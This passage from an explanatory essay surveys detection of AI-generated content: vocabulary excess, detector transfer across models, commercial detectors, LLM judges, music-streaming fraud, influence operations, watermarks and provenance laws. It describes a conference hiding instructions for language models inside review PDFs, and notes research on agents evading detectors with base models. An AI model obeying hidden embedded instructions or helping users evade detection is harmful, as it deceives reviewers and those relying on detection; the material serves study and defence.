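This formula turns a mild preference into a dominant habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people and a base model both end 10% of their essays with a neat moral, and that such essays score one point higher. If β is 0.25, each essay with a moral becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely relative to the others, and the model's share of essays with a moral rises to 86%. That habit alone would give a detector an edge of 0.76.

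The raters may be right every time to prefer the essay with the moral, but they see only two essays at a time, so they can't notice that nearly all the others end the same way. A model can therefore write better than most people and still be easy to recognise. Real post-training only approximates the formula, and developers use several methods. Still, the narrowing fits the finding in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* that assistant training tends to make text easier to detect.

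### Excess words and shared styles

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues used such habits to estimate how many biomedical abstracts had passed through a language model. They took the frequency of each word in the years before ChatGPT, projected it forward, and compared the projection with what authors published in 2024. The difference is the word's excess. If models helped with a share f of the abstracts, a word appears in a share a of those and a share h of the rest, then

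excess = f × (a − h).

Since a − h can't be more than 1, f must be at least as large as the excess. If a word was expected in 2% of abstracts but appeared in 12%, people used models to help write at least 10% of the abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because no model uses the word every time.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, cite an estimate that models helped to write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024, and about 40% for some combinations of country and field. The method assumes that scientists did not independently start using the words typical of model output, and it does not identify which abstracts a model helped to write.

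Models from the same period share much of this vocabulary. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. For each model, they trained a detector on its rewrites, starting from RoBERTa, a small language model, and set the threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. The detector trained on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, but one trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model. Across all 253 pairs of models, the more their vocabularies differed, the worse the detectors transferred (rank correlation −0.85).

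Models from the same company also tend to share a writing style. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models could name the company whose model wrote a story, news article or opinion piece, without web access or a list of candidates. The texts came from 34 models made by 11 companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and did as well on texts from two models released after it. It cited traits such as hedged claims for OpenAI's GPT models, dashes with spaces around them for Claude, and strings of adjectives for Google's Gemini, but these may not be the real basis of its answers.

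Typewriter examiners would call a house style a class characteristic. Companies can share a house style, as typewriter makers did when they bought type from the same supplier. Opus 5.5 identified the company for only 20% of texts from the other eight. Opus 5.5 and two other strong models attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that Moonshot had trained on Claude's output.

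### What happens when a new model arrives

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested whether a detector trained on a company's earlier models would detect text from the next one. For 18 of the 20 models that had a predecessor in the study, the detector caught at least 85% of the rewrites. It caught 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in 2026. These two models also had the vocabularies farthest from their predecessors'. The table compares several ways of detecting Muse-Glimmer.

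| Detector | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught | Human abstracts flagged | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Meta's three earlier models | 3.8% | 1% | 0.03 |
| Trained on Muse-Glimmer alone | 97.4% | 1% | 0.96 |
| One detector trained on all 23 models | 66.2% | 0.8% | 0.65 |
| 23 detectors, flagging if any one does | 98.6% | 11.9% | 0.87 |

The first two rows separate staleness from shrinkage. Detectors trained on the same model they were tested on had a median TPR of 99.9%, an edge of 0.99. On Muse-Glimmer, the edge was 0.03 before retraining and 0.96 after, so staleness accounts for 0.93 of the 0.96 lost and shrinkage for about 0.03.

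The result is a favourable case, because each detector was trained and tested on the same kind of abstract, rewritten with the same instructions. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Its classifiers used 30 measurable features, such as the variety of the vocabulary. They did well within each of two standard collections of texts, but much worse when trained on one and tested on the other. The most informative features also differed between the collections. The human texts in one were largely fiction, and those in the other came from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Some image detectors also seem to have learned features specific to their datasets.

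Updating a detector for new models can also make it miss text from older ones, which stays in circulation. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, detectors trained on the three newest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Running one detector per model solves this, but each adds its own false positives. If the errors were independent, 23 detectors with a false positive rate of 1% would together flag 1 − 0.99²³, or 21%, of human abstracts. Because the errors overlapped, they flagged 11.9%. A stricter threshold shared by all the detectors removed most of these false flags, but together they then missed one in six Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

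### Commercial detectors and outside tests

The best-studied commercial detector, made by the company Pangram, is a neural network of the type used in language models, trained to separate human from machine text. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a training method meant to keep false positives rare. Emi and Spero ran an early version of the detector on large amounts of human writing and collected the texts it wrongly flagged. A language model then wrote a "synthetic mirror" of each, a text on the same subject, and the network trained on both. Because the subject is the same, the network has to learn to tell them apart by other differences.

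*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's own figures for the version released in July 2026. The false positive rate was 0.0041%, the detector missed 0.34% of machine texts, and the AUC was 0.9916. These figures can't all describe one set of texts, because a detector with those two error rates must have an AUC of at least 0.996. The AUC presumably comes from a harder test or a different way of averaging.

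Outside tests support the low FPR. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, summarises a study in which the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai with open-source software. They set each threshold to maximise TPR minus FPR, and also varied it to reflect how heavily an institution weighs each kind of error. Pangram's error rates were close to zero, while open-source tools flagged up to 78% of human texts.

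In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero both correctly labelled all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from three recent models. The test is too small to show that false positives are very rare, because a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag none of 200 human texts about one time in seven.

Later tests were larger. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period and on a multilingual benchmark. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) used 100 abstracts from 2010 and counterparts written by several models, including GPT-5.4, which had just been released. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1 on documents from 24 public datasets, but two of the researchers, Bradley Emi and Jenna Russell, also co-wrote the Pangram 4 report.

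| Test | Pangram version | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hitting a Moving Target* | 3.2 | 0 of 100 | 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 20% (Muse-Glimmer) to 93.5% (GPT-5) |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 71% of non-English texts |
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 97% of fully AI-written texts |

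The FPR hardly varies in these tests, but the TPR does. The rows don't show a trend, because the tests used different texts. The detector in the first row seems to have been out of date, since Pangram probably hadn't yet trained it on GPT-5.4, and version 3.3.2 did much better on the same abstracts. Pangram's *Model Card* (2026) lists better detection of GPT-5.4 and later models among the changes in version 3.3. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, a model's release date did not predict how often Pangram missed its text, and GPT-5 was the easiest model to detect.

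A detector with a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 0.02% still gives trustworthy flags. About 91% of them would be correct even if only 1% of abstracts were machine-written, but the detector would miss four in five machine-written abstracts.

Commercial detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second group AI-written or mixed. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison shows only that at least one detector was wrong about each of these 118.

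Epoch AI tested mid-2026 versions of the detectors Pangram and GPTZero and found that each missed about 10% of one kind of machine-written passage.

### People and general models as detectors

People can also learn to recognise the style. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Jenna Russell and colleagues found that people who often used chatbots for writing could accurately judge whether an article was AI-generated. The majority vote of five such people was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Their cues included vocabulary, sentence structure and a lack of originality. The 35 students who judged GPT-2-era text without help in 2019 were right 54% of the time, so experience with the models seems to matter more than how well the models write.

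A majority vote is more accurate than the individual judges if they make different errors. If five judges were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99.1% of the time. The gain is smaller when judges rely on the same cues.

General-purpose models used to be poor detectors. Desai and colleagues measured the change with 72 models from 13 companies, released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model got one document at a time and the same instructions, without examples or tools, and had to list its evidence before deciding who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose was 55% for GPT-4o in 2024, 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. All the models saw the same documents, so the older ones had missed evidence that was already there.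 Among the 61 models that had a capability score, the correlation between accuracy and general ability was 0.94.

Ten of the models also judged the full collection, which had 36,427 documents after Desai and colleagues removed refusals and unclear labels. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Gemini flagged one of the 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents to run, and Pangram cost $376.

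The models might have seen these public documents in training, so Desai and colleagues repeated the test on 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended. Accuracy fell by no more than 3.4 points. On 1,000 later news articles, the models agreed with Pangram 93% to 98% of the time. Relying on dates was a rarer shortcut, but it did mislead the models. When Opus 5.5 argued that a text must be human because it mentioned an early date, its accuracy on human ideas in AI prose dropped from 80% to 35%. But changing every year in 190 dated documents to 2026 altered at most four verdicts.

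*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* found that the judging model's generation matters more than the writing model's. It also reports false positives and false negatives separately. Each of its 15 models wrote 1,000 texts and judged all 15,000, along with 1,000 human texts.

| Generation of judge | Oldest writers missed | Middle writers missed | Newest writers missed | Human texts flagged |
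|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The newest judges' average edge drops from 0.89 on the oldest writers to 0.83 on the newest, but the eight judges vary in quality. GPT-5.5, one of the best, was right about 99% of the time on both, with a difference of about 0.2 percentage points, so it found almost as much evidence in text from 2026 as in text from 2023. The average false positive rate of 3.6% is far too high for use on students, though the best judges did better.

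*LLMTrace* found the opposite trend with a detector that marks the machine-written passages in a text. The detector's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of machine-written passages it finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.11 higher for each year later a generator was released. It scored only 0.29 to 0.50 on some small, older models, compared with 0.83 to 0.90 on the leading commercial ones. *LLMTrace* attributes the trend to a shortage of texts from small, older models in the detector's training data, so the trend is not evidence that newer models leave stronger artifacts.

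### Texts with more than one author

Most of these tests use texts that are entirely human or entirely machine-made. Many real texts are a mix, and their correct label depends on the definition used. Some benchmarks label a human text as AI prose after any edit by a model, even in one dataset where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on texts that express human ideas in AI prose. Fable 5.2 labelled 81% of these texts correctly under the stricter definition, while ProseLens, a detector trained for the purpose, labelled only 48% correctly.

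False positives rise when an institution acts on partial labels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI". Counting "mixed" labels and less confident labels as well raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. Pangram's rate also rose sharply when "mixed" labels counted. The rate per applicant was higher because each applicant submits several essays. If the rate per essay were 1%, an applicant with five essays would have almost a 5% chance of at least one false flag.

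Identifying which sentences a machine wrote is even harder. *LLMTrace* includes three sets of mixed documents, made up of AI texts that people edited by hand, human texts with gaps that models filled, and human texts that models continued. The better of two detectors scored 0.84 and 0.86 out of 1 at locating the AI passages in the gap-filled and continued texts, but 0.73 on the hand-edited texts.

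*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) questions whether a detector's output shows where a text came from regardless of context. It draws on informal trials of Pangram 4.1, not a systematic evaluation. It also notes that Pangram's percentages are the detector's output, not an independent measurement of how much of a text a machine wrote.

### Length, second languages and unusual models

Short texts contain little evidence for a detector to use, and Pangram requires at least 50 words. Pangram (2025) reports that "delve" appeared nearly 15 times as often in the AI writing it had collected as in the human writing. If one text in ten is machine-made, a single "delve" raises the odds that a text is machine-made from 1:9 to about 15:9, or a probability of 62%. More than a third of accusations based on that word alone would be wrong.

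Detectors that work through a document piece by piece do worse on long texts. The detector in *LLMTrace* found 84% of machine-written passages in texts of up to 200 words, but only 15% in texts of 2,000 words or more. About 95% of its flags were correct at any length. According to Pangram, an earlier version of its detector sometimes labelled the later parts of AI documents over 2,000 words as human, and version 3.3 greatly reduced this error.

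People writing in a second language tend to use more common words, and detectors based on predictability can misclassify their writing as machine-generated. Geng and Poibeau cite an evaluation in which every detector was highly sensitive to the writer's proficiency. In 2024 Emi and Spero said their detector, Pangram, had no bias against non-native writers of English. Yet the *Model Card* for version 3.3 lists fewer false positives on non-native English as an improvement, so earlier versions must have produced some. Pangram also observed slightly more false positives on human writing that had passed through Google Translate.

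Detection is also weaker in languages other than English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English machine texts and an open-source model caught 36%. The gap shows that the texts contained much evidence that the open-source model missed.

Base models have no assistant style because they have not gone through post-training. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* reports that a commercial detector flagged text from larger base models less often, which fits the idea that detectors rely mainly on assistant style. Ordinary chatbot users get text from post-trained models, so developers have had little reason to train most detectors to recognize anything else.

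Diffusion language models start with a blank stretch of text, fill in many words at once and revise the least certain ones over several rounds. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (Tarım and Onan, 2025) compared a diffusion model, LLaDA, with a conventional one, LLaMA. Both rephrased 500 scientific abstracts and wrote new ones from the titles alone. The table gives average perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, and the variation in sentence length relative to the average.

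| Measure | Human abstracts | LLaMA | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, rephrased abstracts | 43.0 | 18.4 | 44.6 |
| Perplexity, new abstracts | 43.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |
| Variation in sentence length, rephrased | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Variation in sentence length, new | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Tarım and Onan conclude that detectors built for conventional models will miss diffusion text. The first row supports this for detectors that look only at predictability. But LLaDA's rephrasings kept more of the original wording than LLaMA's, so some of their human-like unpredictability probably came from the human-written originals. When LLaDA wrote from a title alone, its text was more predictable than LLaMA's, and its sentence lengths were further from the human pattern. Tarım and Onan did not run any detector on the texts, and LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

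## Detectors at work against misuse

Making a song, an article or a picture with AI is usually legal, so even a correct flag from a detector does not prove fraud or deception. Someone still has to connect the item to fake listeners, an invented journalist or a broken rule. How much artifacts help make that connection varies widely with the kind of misuse.

### Streaming fraud

Music streaming services pay royalties according to how often listeners play a song, so fraudsters upload songs and have automated accounts play them. The French service Deezer has used artifacts to combat this fraud since January 2025. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. In a survey for Deezer, 97% of people who heard two AI songs and one real one could not tell which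 was which.

Like latent diffusion models, many music generators use one network to compose a compressed version of the song and a decoder to turn it into sound. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) trained Deezer's first published detector using only the traces that decoders leave. They compressed and restored 25,000 real tracks in nine ways, then trained a small network to tell the copies from the originals, much as Liu and colleagues later did with photographs. The network was 99.8% accurate, and it recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, a complete generator whose decoder was among those in the training data.

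The trace in AI-generated music comes from the same zero-insertion step that leaves grids in generated pictures. According to *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), enlarging a signal by a factor of 8 in this way produces five peaks in its spectrum. If a decoder turns 6,000 values a second into 48,000, the peaks are at 0, 6,000, 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000 Hz. Their positions depend on the decoder's design, so training the same design on new music doesn't move them.

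A different decoder design moves the artifacts, and the detector becomes outdated. When Afchar and colleagues trained the detector on one family of decoders and tested it on another, it usually caught almost nothing. Further training on the new decoder restored its accuracy. The researchers compare this upkeep to updating antivirus software.

Deezer estimates in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that its current tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At those rates, on a day with 90,000 tracks of each kind, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag at most nine human ones. The miss rate presumably covers only generators Deezer knows about, since nobody can count the misses from an unknown one.

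Nine wrong flags a day still add up to more than 3,000 a year. Deezer removes flagged tracks from its recommendations and playlists, so a wrongly flagged musician loses listeners. To reduce such errors, the company labels whole albums instead of single tracks.

To establish fraud, Deezer needs evidence that plays are fake, which the artifacts do not provide. In 2025 it classed up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks as fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. AI tracks make up 1–3% of streams, so if 85% of those are fake, those fake plays account for 0.85–2.55% of all streams, or roughly a tenth to a third of the fraud. Most fake plays therefore go to tracks that the detector has not flagged.

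The artifacts do help investigators decide where to look. By the same arithmetic, about 6–7% of the streams of unflagged tracks are fraudulent, compared with 85% for flagged ones. According to Michigan Public (2025), Deezer identified the AI songs and removed them from its playlists to see how many people would still play them. About 70% of the songs' remaining streams turned out to be fraudulent.

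AI songs also weaken an older warning sign of streaming fraud. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, says fraudsters used to play a few tracks millions of times, which was easy to spot. Now they can spread the plays across millions of generated songs, playing each only a few thousand times. Michael Smith of North Carolina did something similar with hundreds of thousands of AI songs bought from a co-conspirator, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). The Washington Times (2026) reports that thousands of fake accounts played them continuously. Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8 million. His crime was the fake listening, which would have been just as illegal if he had written the songs himself.

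### Influence operations

Artifacts matter much less in exposing covert propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of what it published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. A perfect text detector would have correctly labelled that research as human-written. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and audio scripts, some of which drew fact-checks and official denials. But they used it mainly for reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT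 Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

OpenAI could read those reports because the operators wrote them on its service. It also saw that they wrote mostly in Russian and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. An editor or a fact-checker in Peru has none of this evidence. The reports also called for scepticism, because the operators took credit in them for events they had nothing to do with.

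The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to polish long English texts and to write to editors. A detector might have flagged the articles, but an honest reporter writing in a second language may use ChatGPT the same way. The bylines were false, so an editor would have learned more by checking whether the author existed.

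Generated text did provide the first lead in another case, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community in Israel. The operators had told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. But the institute's website carried an article that did not come from OpenAI's models and called a German government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light. Someone had apparently machine-translated a Slavic draft, leaving an artifact much more revealing than any word frequency.

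OpenAI then checked 36 articles on the site, which anyone could have done with a search engine, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One article on migration was attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

A mistake here could cut off an innocent customer or publicly tie a real organisation to a foreign government. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute, but it did not settle how they were related to the operators in Russia.

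### Why many items are easier to judge than one

An editor's slip could explain one wrongly attributed article, but not 34 copied articles out of 36. Artifacts are likewise stronger evidence when they recur across samples, as Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem on multiple samples predicts.

Tom's Hardware describes a case in which a reporter from a site called The Wire by Acutus emailed someone loaded questions and would accept only written answers. The recipient passed the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Johnston ran it through a detector, then had all 94 articles in the site's archive scanned. The detector rated 69% of them as entirely machine-generated. The site turned out to be an automated system that drafted stories and sent bots with fake bylines to collect quotes.

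If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human articles, a flag on the email alone would have left room for doubt. But at that rate, it would flag about one of 94 human articles on average, and five or more only about 0.3% of the time, so bad luck cannot explain 65 flags.

They do not rule out a shared cause, such as a single author with an unusual style or an editor who ran every article through the same grammar software. The written-only interviews and fake bylines helped rule that out, because a quirk of style would not explain invented reporters.

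### Essays and peer reviews

A teacher usually has only one essay to judge, and the student has much to lose. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had accused a final-year nursing student of using AI while she was applying for jobs. The university took about six months to clear her, and during that time her transcript listed her results as withheld.

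ABC counted nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals at the university in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the numbers overstated but confirmed that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. It had relied partly on Turnitin's AI detector, and some students had to hand over notes and browsing histories to defend themselves. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

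Vanderbilt University in Tennessee had switched off the same tool in August 2023. Turnitin put its false positive rate at about 1%. Vanderbilt pointed out that its students had submitted 75,000 papers in 2022, so the tool could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Newer detectors have false positive rates far below 1%, but an accused student still can't inspect the evidence behind a flag. Drafts, a document's edit history or a conversation about the essay give both sides evidence they can examine and dispute.

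Scientific conferences have the same problem with peer reviews, and two have handled it in opposite ways. After the machine-learning conference ICLR published its reviews for 2026, Pangram ran its detector on about 76,000 of them and rated 21% as fully AI-generated. That is good evidence about the reviews as a group, but acting on any one review would require trusting the detector's rating of that review alone.

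The organisers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, wanted to punish individuals, so they planted a marker instead of relying on accidental traces. In each PDF they hid from human readers an instruction for language models to include two phrases in the review, chosen at random from a list of about 170,000. In March 2026 they reported that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models had submitted reviews containing the planted phrases. Staff checked each case by hand, and the conference rejected 497 papers connected with the offenders.

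The chance of drawing any given pair of phrases was less than 1 in 10 billion, the same figure Osborn calculated for typewriters. Here the phrases really were independent, because the organisers chose them at random.

### Receipts and news pictures

Employees can also use generators to make receipts for meals they never bought. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that, according to the software company AppZen, AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents AppZen found in September, up from none a year earlier. The software companies use to catch these receipts checks an image's metadata, which may name the generator, and looks for oddities across claims, such as the same waiter's name and time of day on several receipts.

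Payment records are stronger evidence than either. A card statement shows whether the money left the account, however convincing the receipt looks. Errors also do little harm, because a wrongly flagged employee can produce the statement and a missed fake costs about as much as a dinner. A company can therefore use a detector with a fairly high false positive rate to choose which claims to query.

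A news agency can check a picture by asking people who were there. On 22 May 2023, a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and the US stock market dipped for a few minutes. The local fire department announced the same morning that there had been no explosion. Fences and pillars in the picture merged oddly, but the fire department's announcement would have shown it was false even if the picture had been flawless. The first warning in the SalamPix affair also came from people, in a tip.

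The opposite error, mistaking a real photograph for an AI-generated one, can discredit a true report, as people tried to do in posts about Erfan Kouchari's photographs from Tehran. Newsrooms can defend such pictures with the original camera files and other photographs of the same scene.

### How a watermark works

Watermarks are added deliberately, like the yellow dots that colour printers leave on paper. Google's SynthID puts them in images, video, audio and text, using a different method for each.

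Google DeepMind described the text version in the journal *Nature* in 2024. A simplified version works as follows.

1. The model draws two candidates for the next word, using its normal probabilities.
2. A secret key, combined with the last few words, gives every word in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin.
3. The system keeps the candidate with the value 1, or picks at random if the two have the same value.
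4. To check a text later, a detector with the key works out the value of every word and takes the average.

Human writing averages about 0.5, because the writer doesn't know the key. If the two candidates always differed, watermarked text would average 0.75, since at least one of two coins shows a 1 three quarters of the time. But both draws often produce the same word, which leaves nothing to choose. If that happens half the time, the average falls to 0.625.

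With a threshold that flags 1% of human texts, this simple watermark would catch about 28% of 50-word passages, 89% of 200-word passages and 99.7% of 400-word passages. Google's version runs many rounds of the contest for each word, which gives more evidence from the same text. Averaged over all possible keys, every word keeps its original probability, so the text should not get worse. Google tested this on nearly 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot and found no difference in how users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

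A text can carry a watermark only where the model could have chosen different words. A correct list of prime numbers therefore cannot carry one, and OpenAI's withdrawn classifier could not tell whether a person or an AI had written such a list. The watermark is also weaker when the model is more certain of its next word. If two draws of the next word coincide 80% of the time, the simple watermark detects only about 18% of 200-word passages. Post-training, which gives assistants their recognisable style, also tends to make models more certain and therefore harder to watermark.

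Images offer much more room for a watermark than text does. SynthID uses one network to change the pixels slightly and another, trained alongside it, to find the change after someone has cropped or compressed the picture. Heavy editing or paraphrasing can still weaken watermarks in any medium.

Unlike an artifact, a watermark doesn't disappear as generators improve, and its designer can calculate the false positive rate from the key, without collecting samples of everything people write. But only someone with access to the key or the company's checking tool can detect it.

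### Signed records

A different approach is to keep a provenance record, which lists the camera or generator that produced a file and the changes editing software made to it. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. The record also contains a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the contents. The maker of the camera or software then signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature.

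A valid signature shows that the signer vouched for the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but it does not show that the scene was real. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged event or of a screen. The signature is also only as reliable as the device that makes it. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer got one to sign a picture it should not have signed.

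Leica, Sony and Google sell cameras or phones that can sign photographs, and Google's Pixel 10 signs every picture taken with its camera app. OpenAI attaches C2PA records to the images it generates. Many websites strip these records when a user uploads a file, so viewers can infer almost nothing about a picture from a missing record. A watermark in the pixels usually survives the upload, so some companies use both records and watermarks.

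### Laws that require marking

Several governments no longer leave this to the companies.

| Where | Main duty | In force |
|---|---|---|
| China | Visible labels on AI content and a hidden marker in the file's metadata, which platforms must look for | 1 September 2025 |
| India | Labels on synthetic images, audio and video, and lasting metadata where technically feasible | 20 February 2026 |
| European Union (AI Act, Article 50) | Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can read | 2 August 2026 |
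| California (SB 942) | Generators with over a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure in images, audio and video and offer a free checking tool | 2 August 2026 |

EU legislators agreed to give generators already on the market a few more months to comply. California's law does not cover text. From 2027, it will also require large platforms to show users any provenance data in a file. Makers of cameras sold in California must offer a signing option on models first produced from 2028.

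### Generators that do not take part

These laws bind companies that a regulator can identify and fine. They have little effect on a person who runs an openly available model at home and controls the software that adds the watermark. A watermark detector can catch only fakes that carry the watermark, so if participating companies make 80% of all AI images, its true positive rate across all AI images is at most 80%. The rate may be close to zero for images from a propaganda agency that chose its generator to avoid detection.

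Labels that depend on the uploader have the same weakness, since a fraudster has no reason to use them. According to TechRadar, some of Deezer's rivals rely on optional tags that distributors and record companies use to declare a song AI-made. Deezer can label AI-made songs without the uploader's cooperation because the decoder leaves its peaks in the sound.

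## What the history implies for how long the edge lasts

Typewriter examiners, camera examiners and people who look for generated images have all lost traces that they relied on, and they usually found others. Their experience suggests an argument about the future:

1. Every production process leaves regularities in its output.
2. Makers remove the regularities that customers notice and mostly leave the rest alone.
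3. Examiners can collect samples from each new process.
4. So when old artifacts disappear, examiners can find new ones, and detection keeps working as long as somebody updates the detectors.

If this is right, staleness is a permanent maintenance cost and shrinkage never gets very far.

### How well the record fits the premises

The record supports the claim that every process leaves regularities. Nobody built the two perfect typewriters that Osborn imagined, and laser printers, camera sensors and image decoders all leave traces their makers did not intend. But a detector can identify generated pictures only by regularities that photographs lack, so detection could fail even if every process leaves regularities.

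New traces were also often weaker than the old ones. A typist could move a chipped type ball to another typewriter, and the bands from a laser printer are better evidence of its model than of the individual machine. Examiners nearly always had some trace to work with, but it did not always let them answer the questions they could answer before.

Cameras fit the premise about customers well, since manufacturers knew about the uneven pixels and did not fix them. Nvidia removed StyleGAN's droplets because they spoiled the pictures, and a detector trained on an older generator still worked on the new images. StyleGAN3 is a partial exception. Nvidia filtered out faint patterns that most people would never notice in a still picture, to stop textures sticking to the screen in video. A detector that relied on the frequency spectrum then stopped working, which shows that makers can remove a hidden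 trace as a side effect of improving something else.

Many readers now recognise the style that post-training gives chatbots, and some dislike it. That gives developers a commercial reason to remove the patterns that text detectors rely on.

Samples are easier to get from a public generator than from any earlier technology. Loison and colleagues sifted through 37,765 pictures to find 1,200 with comparable settings and software, taken on 30 phones. Anyone with a credit card can get thousands of images from a commercial generator in a day. Samples are not this easy to get when only one group has the generator and publishes very little of its output.

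### What is different about generators

Developers train generators to match real data, whereas typewriter makers were not trying to make their machines look like something else. The closest precedent is the duplicate Woodstock typewriter in the Hiss case, which a specialist could still tell from the original under a microscope. Training resembles an automated version of building that duplicate, repeated many millions of times. Brookings' *Fighting deepfakes when detection fails* (2019) uses this point to reject the usual comparison with cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders keep overtaking each other. A fake can in principle be perfect, leaving nothing for a detector to find.

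However, developers do not train only for a perfect match. Post-training pulls chatbots away from the range of human writing, and the training objective of diffusion models gives little weight to the finest detail. Both gaps have lasted through several generations of models, but they last because of what developers choose to optimise, and developers could choose differently. The objection therefore shows that new traces need not always appear, although they have so far.

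Software also changes much faster than machinery. In 1910 Osborn wanted typewriter makers to alter their type at least every five years. In 2018 the computer scientist Siwei Lyu helped show that people in many deepfake videos did not blink. Harwell (2019) reports in *Top AI researchers race to detect ‘deepfake’ videos* that a deepfake creator emailed Lyu two weeks later to say that the latest fakes no longer had this problem.

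Detectors are software too, so they can be updated quickly. The image detector Fleet adapted to a new generator with ten examples and about half an hour of computing, but the result was far from perfect, and somebody must first notice the new generator and get images known to come from it. A fact-checker has much less time for this than a document examiner, who could wait months for a typewriter to turn up because the disputed letter stayed in the court's files.

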